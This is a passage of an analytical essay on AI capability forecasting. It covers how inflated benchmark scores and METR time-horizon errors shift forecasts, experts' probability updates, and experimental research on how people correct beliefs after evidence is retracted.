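A forecaster who learns that today's scores are inflated therefore needs to know whether the older scores were inflated too. The two-point trend in this example somewhat exaggerates how much one bad measurement changes the slope, because a real trend line is fitted to results from many systems.

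A constant error causes a delay only if the forecaster chose the target independently of the scores, for example because half a year seemed a typical length for a research project. If the forecaster instead observed how useful systems were at measured horizons of 1, 4 and 16 hours, and projected from this that a measured 1,024 hours would be enough, the target is inflated by the same factor and the error cancels out.

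In a trend forecast, even a short delay can greatly reduce the tail probability. Suppose the forecast for the arrival date is a bell curve centred three years from now, with a standard deviation of one year. The chance of arrival within two years is 16%. Moving the centre to four years reduces that chance to 2%, a much larger proportional change than in the median. But if the forecaster also sees a 5% chance that a breakthrough independent of the trend will bring arrival within two years, the total falls only from 20% to 7%. Most of that 7% comes from the possible breakthrough, which further evidence of a slower trend would not make less likely.

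### How large is the inflation, and has it changed?

The largest direct estimate of k comes from comparing automatic tests with human judgement. METR (2026) asked four open-source maintainers to review 296 AI-written solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks. The reviewers didn't know which code came from AI. They accepted only 68% of 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted years before, so METR scaled its results to allow for strict or inconsistent reviewing. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI solutions that had passed the automatic tests. Some of the rejected code was badly written or ignored the project's conventions, and some didn't fix the problem or broke something else.

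The gap was even larger when measured in time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when automatic tests graded its work and about 8 minutes when maintainers did, which METR describes as roughly a sevenfold overstatement. If the overstatement were sevenfold at every date, and the trend doubled every 131 days, the formula would give a delay of about a year.

That estimate may be too high for forecasting. The AI systems had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR doesn't claim that the systems were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards. In a smaller study of 18 tasks, METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests 38% of the time, and none of the 15 solutions that METR reviewed was ready to use. But METR guessed that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each solution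 that passed, about a third of the time the original work had taken. Whether such code counts as a success depends on the event being forecast. An AI system that has to run a research project without help can't rely on a person to fix its code, though it might fix the code itself if another AI system pointed out the faults.

METR couldn't establish whether the inflation has grown. The ratio between the two horizons was about 2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the oldest of the five models, and about 20 for GPT-5, which fits a growing k, but it was only about 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest. The tasks covered too narrow a range of lengths to give a reliable trend, and METR's interval for the difference in doubling times ran from −158 months to +2. A forecaster can use the study to estimate the level of inflation, but needs other evidence to estimate how it changes over time.

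ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) examined the effect of errors in the human completion times. METR has few human attempts at some tasks and only an educated guess for others. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in all the variations tested. With a doubling time of 131 days, a factor of 2.3 is about five months of growth. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it had, the times for those tasks would be too short and the doubling time might be wrong.

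The choice of tasks has a larger effect on the slope. When METR expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and repaired some faulty ones, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. For the six doublings in the example, this brings arrival forward by about seven months, even though GPT-4 turned out to be less capable than METR had thought.

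Other errors have mainly affected the newest systems. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported a mistake in its statistical model that had raised recent horizons more than earlier ones, and correcting it lowered some of the newest by up to 20%. Uncertain task lengths probably inflate the newest horizons too. The tasks with the longest estimated times are likely to include many overestimates, just as the highest scorers in a noisy exam include many who were lucky, and only the best systems' horizons depend heavily on those tasks. METR roughly estimated that removing this bias would cut the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40% and would hardly change the figures for models before Opus 4.5. In the two-point example, cutting only the latest measurement by 36% delays arrival by almost a year, compared with four months if the same cut applies at every date.

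The top of the range is so poorly measured that a better performance can produce a lower horizon. When METR recalculated the figure for Opus 4.6 as if the model had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The actual failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently, so it reached 50% at a longer task length, and the collection had no tasks over 30 hours to constrain the far end. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

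Some doublings of task length may also be harder for AI systems than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks from the results of 26 AI systems instead of assuming that it follows human time. Difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. By METR's revised estimates, time horizons rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which spans most of the range where difficulty hardly increased. Some of the growth since 2023 came from that easier range, so a forecaster extrapolating from 16 hours should give more weight to the growth since systems passed half an hour.

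Despite these faults, the AI Futures Project considered METR's trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. For a forecaster who uses it, an error in the level of the horizons probably shifts the forecast by months or about a year. An error confined to the newest systems could be more serious, and it is also more likely, because METR has too few long tasks for those systems.

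### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, has a good record on questions like these. She came third of 421 in the survey on AI progress in 2025 that Epoch AI analysed. In January 2026 she published forecasts for the end of the year on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Her median for the longest time horizon was 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours. She also gave small probabilities to four extreme events, including 10% for nearly full automation of AI research, which she defined as the point at which the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its speed.

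By March, the first of these forecasts looked far too low. METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra did not trust the exact number, since its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so she relied more on the results for individual tasks. The collection had 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person over eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. In a post on Planned Obsolescence (2026), she raised her expectation for the end of the year from 24 hours to over 100. That is a little more than two doublings, or about a year of progress at the rate she had assumed in January.

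Cotra's probability for automated AI research ended up back at 10%. After her January post, other forecasters, some of whom expected faster progress in general than she did, told her that 10% seemed high. The new evidence then made it feel "in the right ballpark again", so it favoured early automation, but only enough to offset those doubts. Cotra explained that AI research involves more than software engineering, and that AI systems were still worse than people at research judgement and creativity. She thought automation much more likely in the next three to five years than in 2026. The programming results mainly brought forward the dates in scenarios where automation takes several years, and did less to raise the probability that every remaining obstacle disappears within ten months.

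Cotra also saw a reason the trend might speed up. A task that takes an hour is hard to divide among several people, but a project that takes a year usually consists of many shorter jobs. If AI systems could reliably complete 80-hour tasks, some of them might manage a large project while others did the pieces. She doubted that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. But if 80 hours were enough, the trend example would need only 2.3 doublings instead of 6 to get there from 16 hours, and arrival would take 14 months instead of three years. Uncertainty about the required task length can therefore affect the forecast more than inflated scores do.

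In August, in another post on Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra reviewed ten practical milestones she had also set in January. She had given five of them about an 80% chance of being reached by the end of the year, and the five harder ones about 20%. AI systems had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad. They could probably also produce a simple visual novel, and their new mathematical results fulfilled the spirit of a prediction about publishing in a top journal. They were still far from being able to organize a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but wrote that she didn't necessarily think she should "mechanically increase" her probabilities for the extreme events. Her main reason, given in a footnote, was that she had chosen the milestones partly because they were easy to specify,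 and such tasks are also easier for AI.

This is a good reason to treat the milestones as weak evidence about AI research, where deciding what to work on is much of the job. But it doesn't fully explain the surprise, because Cotra knew in January how she had chosen the tasks, and AI still completed them earlier than she had forecast. Either AI was progressing faster in general than she had expected, or its advantage on easily specified tasks was larger. The first explanation should raise the probability of automated research, while the second should barely affect it. The results gave some support to the second, because mathematics, where a computer can often check a proof, was furthest ahead of her forecasts, and event planning was not ahead.

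Greenblatt had drawn a bolder conclusion from similar evidence in March. He had expected AI systems' time horizons to be about four times as long on programming tasks that are cheap and easy to check as on METR's tasks, but the ratio appeared to be about 20. Redwood Research reports that he nearly doubled his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, from 15% to a little under 30%, even though the surprise concerned only one kind of task. He argued that the tasks were hard enough to show greater general ability, and that doing them well would speed up AI research because some of them are part of it. Systems could also keep correcting their own mistakes on such tasks, and he thought this was already making their horizons double faster and faster. He acknowledged that AI judgement was improving more slowly. His forecast differs from Cotra's partly because of the deadlines,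 since a system that is good at checkable tasks has far more time to contribute to research by the end of 2028 than by the end of 2026.

The size of the surprise also matters. Cotra's probabilities implied that about five of the ten milestones would happen by the end of the year. About 60% of the period had passed by mid-August, so at an even pace she should have seen about three, and she had seen three or four. Most of the milestones were more likely to come late in the year, so the result is somewhat more surprising than this comparison suggests, but the surprise is still small. If the result was twice as likely in a world where AI research becomes fully automated in 2026 as in one where it doesn't, it would raise a 10% probability of that automation to 18%. If the choice of easy tasks reduces that ratio to 1.2, the probability rises only to 12%.

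The approaching deadline, however, lowers the probability. A 10% chance spread evenly over the period would have fallen to about 4% by mid-August, because most of the time had passed without the event. Returning to 10% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.5. Cotra probably thought the event was more likely late in the year, so the fall would have been smaller. But a forecaster who keeps a probability unchanged as its deadline approaches is usually raising their estimate of the pace of progress, perhaps without noticing.

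Later evidence supports parts of both positions. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that the assessment found Anthropic's capabilities had advanced about twice as fast in the year to October as in the year before, and that AI was probably the main reason they were still advancing so quickly. The early milestones were therefore partly a sign of faster progress, and some increase in August would have been justified. But METR's November evaluation, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also confirmed that AI lags behind on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that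 AI systems had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful.

Cotra called the report on Anthropic the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years and wrote that, taken naively, it implied much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected. She calculated that if AI is doubling the overall pace of progress, it must be speeding up researchers' work about tenfold, because progress also depends on computing power, which AI has not increased in the same way. She hadn't worked on the investigation, and Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check much of the reasoning. Still, the report measures the speed of AI research itself, so forecasters don't have to guess how well skill at Pokémon or Olympiad problems carries over to research.

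### Changing small probabilities

Cotra's forecasts for four extreme events show why forecasters should revise small probabilities in odds rather than percentage points. One event was automated AI research. The others were AI that outperforms the best human expert in every field (5%), AI that could survive and multiply without people (2.5%), and a permanent loss of human control over some AI systems (0.5%). The next table compares adding five percentage points to each probability with doubling its odds.

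| Event by the end of 2026 | January forecast | Five points added | Likelihood ratio this requires | Odds doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research almost fully automated | 10% | 15% | 1.6 | 18% |
| AI better than the top expert in every field | 5% | 10% | 2.1 | 9.5% |
| Self-sufficient AI | 2.5% | 7.5% | 3.2 | 4.9% |
| Permanent loss of control | 0.5% | 5.5% | 11.6 | 1.0% |

Adding five percentage points is a modest change to the first forecast but a very large one to the last. Justifying it for the last forecast would take evidence almost 12 times as likely if control is about to be lost as if it is not. A small probability nearly equals its odds, so doubling the odds roughly doubles the probability.

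Reversing an update in percentage points can even leave a forecast at 0%, which no later evidence could raise. For example, a benchmark might raise a forecast from 1% to 3% before unrelated bad news lowers it to 2%. If the benchmark then proves uninformative, subtracting the two points it added leaves 0%. Reversing the update in odds instead leaves about 0.7%.

Doubling the odds of all four events is only an illustration, because the same news can have a different likelihood ratio for each. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the findings about Anthropic as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. The speed-up showed that research had not so far been held back by a shortage of computing power, but such a shortage might still hold it back later.

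Scenarios help keep such forecasts consistent. Cotra thought the other three events would happen mainly through the automation of AI research around the middle of the year. If that were the only route, her figures would imply that automation had a 50% chance of leading to AI better than every expert by December and a 5% chance of leading to a loss of control. News that halved the probability of automation, without affecting what would follow it, should then also halve the probabilities of the other three events. A benchmark that was evidence only for automation therefore indirectly affects the much smaller probability of losing control.

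### When a small tail decides what to do

Whether the difference between 10% and 5% matters depends on what the forecast is for. Suppose a government can spend $1 million on a precaution that would prevent $100 million of damage if AI takes over most AI research within two years, and would be useless otherwise. The precaution is worth buying if the chance of this happening within two years is above 1%. The first forecaster in this section went from 10% to 5%, which halves the expected benefit from $10 million to $5 million but doesn't change the decision. The second forecaster's median moved by more than nine years, which doesn't change the value of this precaution.

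The decision to fund a 15-year research programme that is useful only if it finishes before the event depends on the middle of the distribution and hardly at all on the 5% tail. The first forecaster's estimate of the chance of finishing in time rises slightly, from 68% to 71%. The second forecaster's estimate rises from 48% to 71%, which could easily decide whether the programme gets funded.

In January, Cotra similarly thought that "nothing too crazy" would most likely happen by the end of 2026, but that society was utterly unprepared if something did. In a Redwood Research post on Anthropic's predictions, Greenblatt gave powerful AI only about a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027, but still thought society was "massively underpreparing" for its risks. Each view is consistent, because even an unlikely event can justify spending far more on preparation if the damage would be great enough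 and preparation would help.

The argument has limits, because almost any expense looks worthwhile if the imagined loss is large enough. The assumed reduction in damage has to be realistic, and the money might do more good elsewhere. Estimates of small probabilities are also unstable, and Greenblatt described his own forecasts as likely to change on further reflection. If the precaution cost $4 million instead of $1 million, it would be worth buying at 5% but not at 3%, and few forecasters could justify choosing one of those probabilities over the other. In a case that close, even a small correction to a benchmark can change the decision, provided the benchmark supported the early scenario.

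## Correcting too little after the evidence is withdrawn

Suppose again that a passed test raises the estimated chance that a system can do original research from 20% to 60%, and that the estimate should fall to 27% when the test proves easy. In experiments, people who learn that a piece of evidence was worthless usually revise their estimates in the right direction, but not far enough. In the most tightly controlled of these experiments, they made about half the correction they should have. A forecaster who made half the correction in log-odds would stop at 43%. With the earlier figures, that forecaster would put the chance of AI doing most AI research within two years at 21% instead of 17%.

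### One truth ball and four noise balls

Withdrawn evidence often concerns politics or health, where people may distrust the correction or dislike its message. *Retractions* (Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis, 2025) avoided these complications by using coloured balls. In each round, a computer chose a yellow or blue "truth ball" with equal probability and put it in a box with four "noise balls", two yellow and two blue. Participants saw the colour of each ball drawn but not whether it was the truth ball, and the ball then went back into the box. After each step they estimated the probability that the truth ball was yellow, and accurate answers improved their chance of a bonus.

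Every round began with two draws. Each of the next two steps was either another draw or a check on an earlier draw, which the computer picked at random. If the checked ball was the truth ball, the check revealed the answer and the round ended. If it was a noise ball, its colour had carried no information, and the researchers called this news a retraction.

The correct answers are easy to calculate. Three of the five balls are yellow if the truth ball is yellow, and two are yellow if it is blue, so a yellow draw has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favor of a yellow truth ball.

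| What the participant has seen | Odds of yellow | Probability of yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 50% |
| Yellow | 1.5 | 60% |
| Yellow, yellow | 2.25 | 69% |
| Yellow, yellow, then "the first draw was noise" | 1.5 | 60% |
| Yellow, yellow, blue | 1.5 | 60% |

Retracting one yellow draw should therefore have the same effect as never having seen it or as seeing a new blue draw. Someone who makes only half of this correction in log-odds stops near 65%.

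The study had 1,212 participants across seven groups. The 366 in the two groups that used the basic design played 32 rounds each. After a retraction, their beliefs were still 3.2 percentage points away, on average, from beliefs formed without the retracted draw. A new draw moved beliefs by 7.4 points on average, while an equivalent retraction moved them by 3.7 points, half as much. Measured in log-odds, the retraction's effect was about 55% smaller than the new draw's.

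The comparison with a new draw rules out several familiar explanations. For example, a person who reacts too little to all information would also react too little to a blue ball. Gonçalves and colleagues prove that if someone distorts the correct probability in any consistent way, a retraction and an equivalent draw must leave them with the same belief. The participants must therefore have treated information differently because it came as a retraction.

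About 70% of participants individually showed the shortfall, so it did not come from a few confused people. But the gap between retractions and new draws was widest when the retraction supported what the participant already believed, and small when it contradicted that belief. News that a test was easy usually contradicts a belief that the test helped to create, so the average of one half may be too pessimistic for forecasters.

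### Why retractions are harder to use

Gonçalves and colleagues think retractions are hard to use because they are informative only in combination with the evidence they withdraw. A yellow draw is evidence about the truth ball by itself, but learning that the first draw was noise is not, because noise is equally likely whichever colour the truth ball has. To use the retraction, someone has to remember that the draw was yellow, work out how much it had changed their estimate, and undo that change. News that a benchmark was easy requires the same steps because it is also undercutting evidence.

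Three measurements fit this account. Participants took about 10% longer to respond to a retraction than to an equivalent draw, their answers were about one percentage point further from the correct probability, and the same person's answers to the same problem were over a third more variable. These results establish that retractions are harder to process, but not that this difficulty causes the whole shortfall. Participants seemed only slightly aware that they were doing worse. Their stated confidence fell by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, so a forecaster can't count on feeling unsure after a poor correction.

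People did better when the retraction concerned the latest draw and they could return to the belief they had held one step earlier. The shortfall then fell to between 35% and 40%. Forecasters can seldom go back this way. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, for example, came after eight months of rising scores, and forecasters had seen plenty of other evidence by then. To undo the update, they would have to work out a combination of beliefs they had never held.

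Participants also updated less after a new draw if they had just seen a retraction, and they were slower and less accurate. If forecasters behave the same way, someone who has just discounted one benchmark may also respond too little to a sound result on another.

Most of the obvious remedies failed. Telling one group with every retraction that a noise ball was uninformative and that they should ignore it made no significant difference. The shortfall also persisted when participants gave an estimate only at the end of a round, so it did not depend on their having committed to an earlier number. It appeared even in rounds with a single draw followed by its retraction. Participants with better scores on a mathematics quiz showed it too, and practice over the 32 rounds did not remove it.

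### The continued influence effect

Psychologists had studied similar behaviour for decades under the name *continued influence effect*. In a well-known experiment by Johnson and Seifert (1994), participants read a series of short reports about a warehouse fire. An early report suggested that carelessly stored flammable materials had caused it, and a later one withdrew the claim. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction* describes the usual comparison group, which never reads about the materials. When asked what could have caused the explosions, people who have read the correction mention the materials less often than people who read only the original claim, but often still more than the comparison group. According to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, this happens even among people who remember the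 correction.

The size of the effect is uncertain, as two meta-analyses give estimates of the influence remaining after a correction that differ by a factor of roughly eight to ten. *Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) covered 6,878 participants and found that false information moved beliefs by 2.4 to 3.1 standard deviations, corrections moved them back by 1.1 to 1.3, and the remaining influence was 0.75 to 1.06. *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants in total and found a remaining correlation of only 0.05, equivalent to about 0.1 standard deviations.

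Such averages can mislead, as a later dispute shows. Chan and Albarracin's *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation* (2023) concluded that attempts to correct false scientific claims were, on average, unsuccessful. After they fixed some coding errors, the average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. But this average combined a positive number, how far people corrected their beliefs, with a negative one, how much of the false belief remained. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five not lost would suggest the diet had done nothing. When Simmons separated the two numbers, corrections moved beliefs by 0.48 and the remaining influence was 0.39. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) made the same objection in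 *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*.

In their *Reply to* Butler and colleagues, Chan and Albarracin (2025) defended the combined measure as a test of whether correction outweighs persistence, and agreed that corrections work, with an average effect of 0.39. Only 28% of the experiments measured both quantities, so Simmons's two averages come largely from different studies and can't be reliably added to conclude that people undo 55% of a false belief, even though that is close to the result with the coloured balls. Chan and Albarracin also found signs that researchers leave weak results of both kinds unpublished, which would make both averages too large. Simmons warns against citing any of these averages as the size of the effect, because the studies differ too much. Still, the studies show that corrections usually work in part. The finding that a correction can make people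 believe the false claim more strongly has mostly failed to replicate.

The meta-analyses are more useful for showing when corrections fail. Walter and Tukachinsky found that a correction works better if it comes from the source of the original claim, and worse if that source was credible, if people had heard the claim repeatedly, or if time had passed. Benchmarks often combine these conditions. OpenAI had assembled SWE-bench Verified itself, which should have helped when it withdrew its support, but by then developers had been reporting scores for more than a year. *Debunking* adds that false beliefs persist more strongly in people who have thought of their own reasons for them, as forecasters routinely do when they publish an explanation of why a result matters.

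Some forecasters may never hear that anything was wrong. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) models how news of a retraction passes from person to person. The news spreads poorly among people who don't know the original finding, because it isn't relevant to them, so a retraction can reach more of the people who need it if it comes after the finding is well known. A quick retraction is easier for each person to use, but it may reach fewer of them.

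### When checkers look only for bad evidence

Someone who barely moves after a retraction isn't necessarily making a mistake. In the experiment with the balls, the computer chose at random which draw to check. Suppose instead that a checker knows which draws were noise and always points to one of them if there are any, choosing at random if there are two. After two yellow draws, the checker announces that the first was noise. This is also some evidence that the second draw wasn't noise, because the checker might have pointed to that one if it had been.

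A yellow noise ball comes up 40% of the time, whatever the truth ball's colour. If the truth ball is yellow, it comes up 20% of the time.

- If the truth ball is yellow, the chance of two yellow draws followed by this announcement is 0.4 × (0.4 × ½ + 0.2) = 0.16.
- If the truth ball is blue, the second draw must also be noise, and the chance is 0.4 × (0.4 × ½) = 0.08.

The likelihood ratio is 2, so the correct belief is 67%, only slightly below the 69% before the announcement. If the checker examines every draw, announces every noise ball and names only the first draw, the second draw must have been the truth ball, and the correct belief rises to 100%.

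| How the checker works | Before the announcement | Correct belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Checks one draw at random | 69% | 60% |
| Points to one noise ball if there is any | 69% | 67% |
| Announces every noise ball, and names only the first | 69% | 100% |

A participant who answers 65% has corrected too little in the first case and slightly too much in the second. Gonçalves and colleagues point out that some published examples of continued influence could therefore be correct reasoning. The objection doesn't apply to their own result because the checks were random.

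The same question arises in benchmark audits. Suppose a system has passed two tests, and the forecaster, who started at 20%, thought each test had an independent 20% chance of being easy. With the pass rates used earlier, each pass has a likelihood ratio of 3.3, and together they raise the forecast to 73%. An auditor then reports that the first test was easy, which lowers its ratio to 1.5. If the auditor examined only that test, the forecast should fall to 55%. But if the auditor examined both tests with a method that catches 80% of easy ones and has no false positives, the clean result for the second test lowers its chance of being easy from 20% to about 5%. The second test's ratio then rises to 5.0, and the forecast should fall only to 65%. A critic who didn't know that the auditor had checked both tests might think the forecaster had corrected too little.

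Evidence that survives an audit deserves more trust only if the audit could have found its faults. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified left out the tasks its model reliably passed, so those tasks are no more trustworthy than before. The filter for SWE-Bench Pro covered the whole benchmark, so the 445 tasks it didn't flag can be trusted somewhat more, mainly to be free of the faults it was good at finding.

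Finding that one test is bad can also be a reason to trust similar tests less. Two benchmarks from the same developer may have the same loopholes, and specialists who misjudged one set of mathematics problems may have misjudged another. A forecaster who thinks a shared fault is likely should give the second test less weight unless the auditor has examined it.

### When a strong milestone becomes a weak one

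A forecaster who has accepted the correction must still decide how much weight the milestone deserves, and people tend to give weak evidence too much weight. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) reports an experiment in which 500 participants saw a card drawn from one of two decks and were asked which deck it came from. The decks differed greatly in some rounds and only slightly in others. Participants nearly always updated in the right direction, but they treated the weakest evidence as more than twice as strong as it was and the strongest as only about two-thirds as strong.

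The explanation offered is that people can easily tell which way evidence points but have only a rough idea of its strength, so their estimates drift towards a middling value. If strength is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the results fit the formula

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

People overreact when the likelihood ratio is below about 1.8 and underreact when it is higher. The next table applies the formula to the forecaster who starts at 20%.

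| True likelihood ratio | Ratio the forecaster acts on | Correct forecast | Predicted forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (the test looks hard) | 3.9 | 60% | 50% |
| 1.5 (the test proves easy) | 1.56 | 27% | 28% |

The formula predicts a fall of 22 points, while the correct fall is 33. Most of the difference arises because the forecaster underreacted to the pass in the first step and so has less to undo. The final forecast is almost right, so the small fall is not a sign of undercorrection.

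This prediction assumes that the forecaster reconsiders the milestone from scratch. If the forecaster instead adjusts the existing belief and covers only half the distance, as people did with the coloured balls, the forecast stops at 38%. This incomplete correction is separate from the misweighting that the formula describes. A draw in the ball experiment had a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The formula predicts that people give such evidence 1.09 times its proper weight, and Gonçalves and colleagues measured 1.08. Their participants weighed evidence of this strength almost correctly and had trouble only when it was withdrawn.

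Overreacting to one weak milestone does little harm, but the errors can accumulate. Ten independent results with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 each should raise a forecast from 20% to 39%. If the forecaster overreacts to each as the formula predicts, the forecast reaches 52%. Augenblick and colleagues found an opposing tendency when participants saw several cards at once. They reacted less to the group than to one card of the same total strength. Overreaction is therefore probably more dangerous for someone who revises a forecast after every small announcement than for someone who reviews the year's results together.

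People might also respond differently when the withdrawn evidence was weak. An earlier draft by Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) mentions work by Bhuller and Sigstad that found people overreacted when some arguably weak information was retracted. People therefore do not always correct too little, and a forecaster who always made an extra allowance for undercorrection would sometimes correct too much.

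### From coloured balls to expert forecasters

The participants in the retraction experiments were online workers who spent about nine seconds on an answer, whereas an expert forecaster can spend an afternoon on one and ask colleagues to check it. The evidence on whether skill helps is mixed. In the card experiments, people misjudged the strength of evidence less if they had more practice or scored better on a short reasoning test. *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change* reports a link between reasoning ability and people's response to corrections. But neither mathematical ability nor practice made a clear difference to how people responded to retractions of coloured balls.

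Both problems also affect professionals. Augenblick and colleagues found the same pattern of overreaction and underreaction in more than five million sports bets and about 20 years of stock-option prices, where people had money at stake. Scientists also continue to cite withdrawn work. Gonçalves and colleagues report that seven of the ten most-cited retracted papers had each received over a hundred citations since retraction, although some of those citations may have been warnings.

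The truth ball's colour was already fixed, whereas forecasters are asked about the future. Fan, Liang and Peng (2022), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, gave people the same information and asked for both kinds of judgement. Participants reacted too little when judging the present state and too much when revising forecasts. A forecaster might therefore underreact to a score when judging what a system can do, and overreact to it when predicting when AI will do most AI research. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, likewise predict overreaction when the situation is complex and the evidence noisy, as in AI forecasting. None of these studies tested how people revise such a forecast when some of the evidence for it is withdrawn.

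The experiment also left out several things that probably make retractions less effective in real life. In the basic design, every draw stayed on the screen, so participants had nothing to remember, and they had no reputation to protect or reason to prefer yellow. The retractions also cancelled the evidence completely, whereas a benchmark usually keeps part of its value, and nobody knows exactly how much. With the balls, an answer of 65% was plainly wrong because the correct answer was 60%. But a forecaster who stops at 43% after learning that a test was easy may have undercorrected, or may think that weaker systems pass it less often than the critics say. Only the forecaster's own estimates of the pass rates can show which.

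## Correcting too much, and dismissing every test once it is passed

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, up from about 2% for earlier models. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician and the main developer of the benchmark, was shocked. He expected o3 to "crush the IMO", the International Mathematical Olympiad, and win an easy gold medal. In March 2025, people who had shared that expectation were taking it back, but AI systems reached the gold-medal standard that July.

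### From FrontierMath to the Olympiad

One of the people who took it back was a former Olympiad silver medallist, who wrote online in March 2025 that "we over-updated". Because o3 was not yet public, the medallist had tested o3-mini, a smaller model that scored 32% on FrontierMath in OpenAI's tests when it could run Python code. As far as the medallist knew, it couldn't solve a single recent Olympiad problem. On KöMaL, a Hungarian competition for school students, it solved about 40% of the five-point problems and very few of the six-point ones, which are the hardest. That put it roughly level with the best eighth-grader in Hungary. One KöMaL problem asks whether a grasshopper can land on every positive whole number exactly once while making a jump of every possible length exactly once. Several ninth-graders solved it, but o3-mini got even the final answer wrong every time.

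The medallist thought the main reason was that FrontierMath problems require only a short final answer, while Olympiad problems require a proof. People who write competition problems find it surprisingly hard to invent creative ones with numerical answers, so many FrontierMath problems might need only a known method and careful calculation. OpenAI's figures fitted this suspicion, because the model had solved 28% of the problems in the tier meant to be hardest, almost the same share as in the whole set. The tiers were therefore a poor guide to what an AI system would find hard.

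Few outsiders could have corrected the benchmark's reputation, because most of the problems were secret. The first public example contained a nonsensical formula that nobody reported for four months, although the medallist thought five minutes were enough to notice the mistake. The problem's author later fixed the formula and believed that AI models had understood what was intended. If a later model had scored 60%, the medallist would not have known whether it had advanced by one school year or reached the level of a researcher.

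Glazer replied that the model in OpenAI's tests had worked under very different conditions. Both o3 and o3-mini had two scores, one of about 10% and one of 25% or more, and Epoch AI's own test of o3-mini had given 11%. He was fairly sure that the public could not get the higher performance. He had also read o3-mini's written reasoning from the high-scoring run. It was extremely long, and in it the model raised objections to its own steps, corrected many of its errors and backtracked until it reached a solution it stated with confidence. The medallist, who had doubted that more reasoning time would help much with proofs, accepted this as a real reason to reconsider, but still wanted OpenAI to publish results on a competition with proofs.

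Those results came in July 2025, when experimental models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six Olympiad problems. Those five were unusually approachable that year. Planned Obsolescence reports that several AI systems earned all 42 points at the next Olympiad, held in Shanghai in July 2026.

### Was the correction in March unreasonable?

Glazer's expectation was wrong about o3 but almost right about the field. In July 2025, the best publicly available model still earned only about a third of the Olympiad's points, so the medallist's description of the models that people could use was quite accurate. But o3-mini's failures were less relevant to a forecaster who wanted to know when any AI system would win gold.

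A hypothetical example shows how large a correction the March evidence could support. Suppose a forecaster gave a 30% chance that an AI system would reach gold in July 2025, and at first assumed that o3's score was five times as likely if a system was going to reach gold then as it would be otherwise.

| What the forecaster takes into account | Likelihood ratio | Chance of gold in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
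| Nothing yet | – | 30% |
| o3's 25%, taken at face value | 5 | 68% |
| The same score, allowing for the difference between answers and proofs | 2, in place of 5 | 46% |
| Also o3-mini's failures on school problems | 0.84 | 42% |
| Also Glazer's report on longer reasoning | 1.5 | 52% |

The failures get a ratio close to 1 because a small public model would probably have struggled in March whether or not a developer's best system won gold in July. The table uses assumed probabilities for such failures of 95% if no system was going to win gold and 80% if one was.

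A forecaster who followed these steps would have cut the estimate sharply in March and then raised it again after Glazer's reply. That correction was reasonable despite the gold medals, since events with a probability of 42% or 52% happen often. Its weak point was the medallist's initial doubt about reasoning time. OpenAI's set-up had roughly tripled o3-mini's score, from 11% to 32%, which was a good reason to expect that developers could get much more out of a model than its users could.

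### Three kinds of overcorrection

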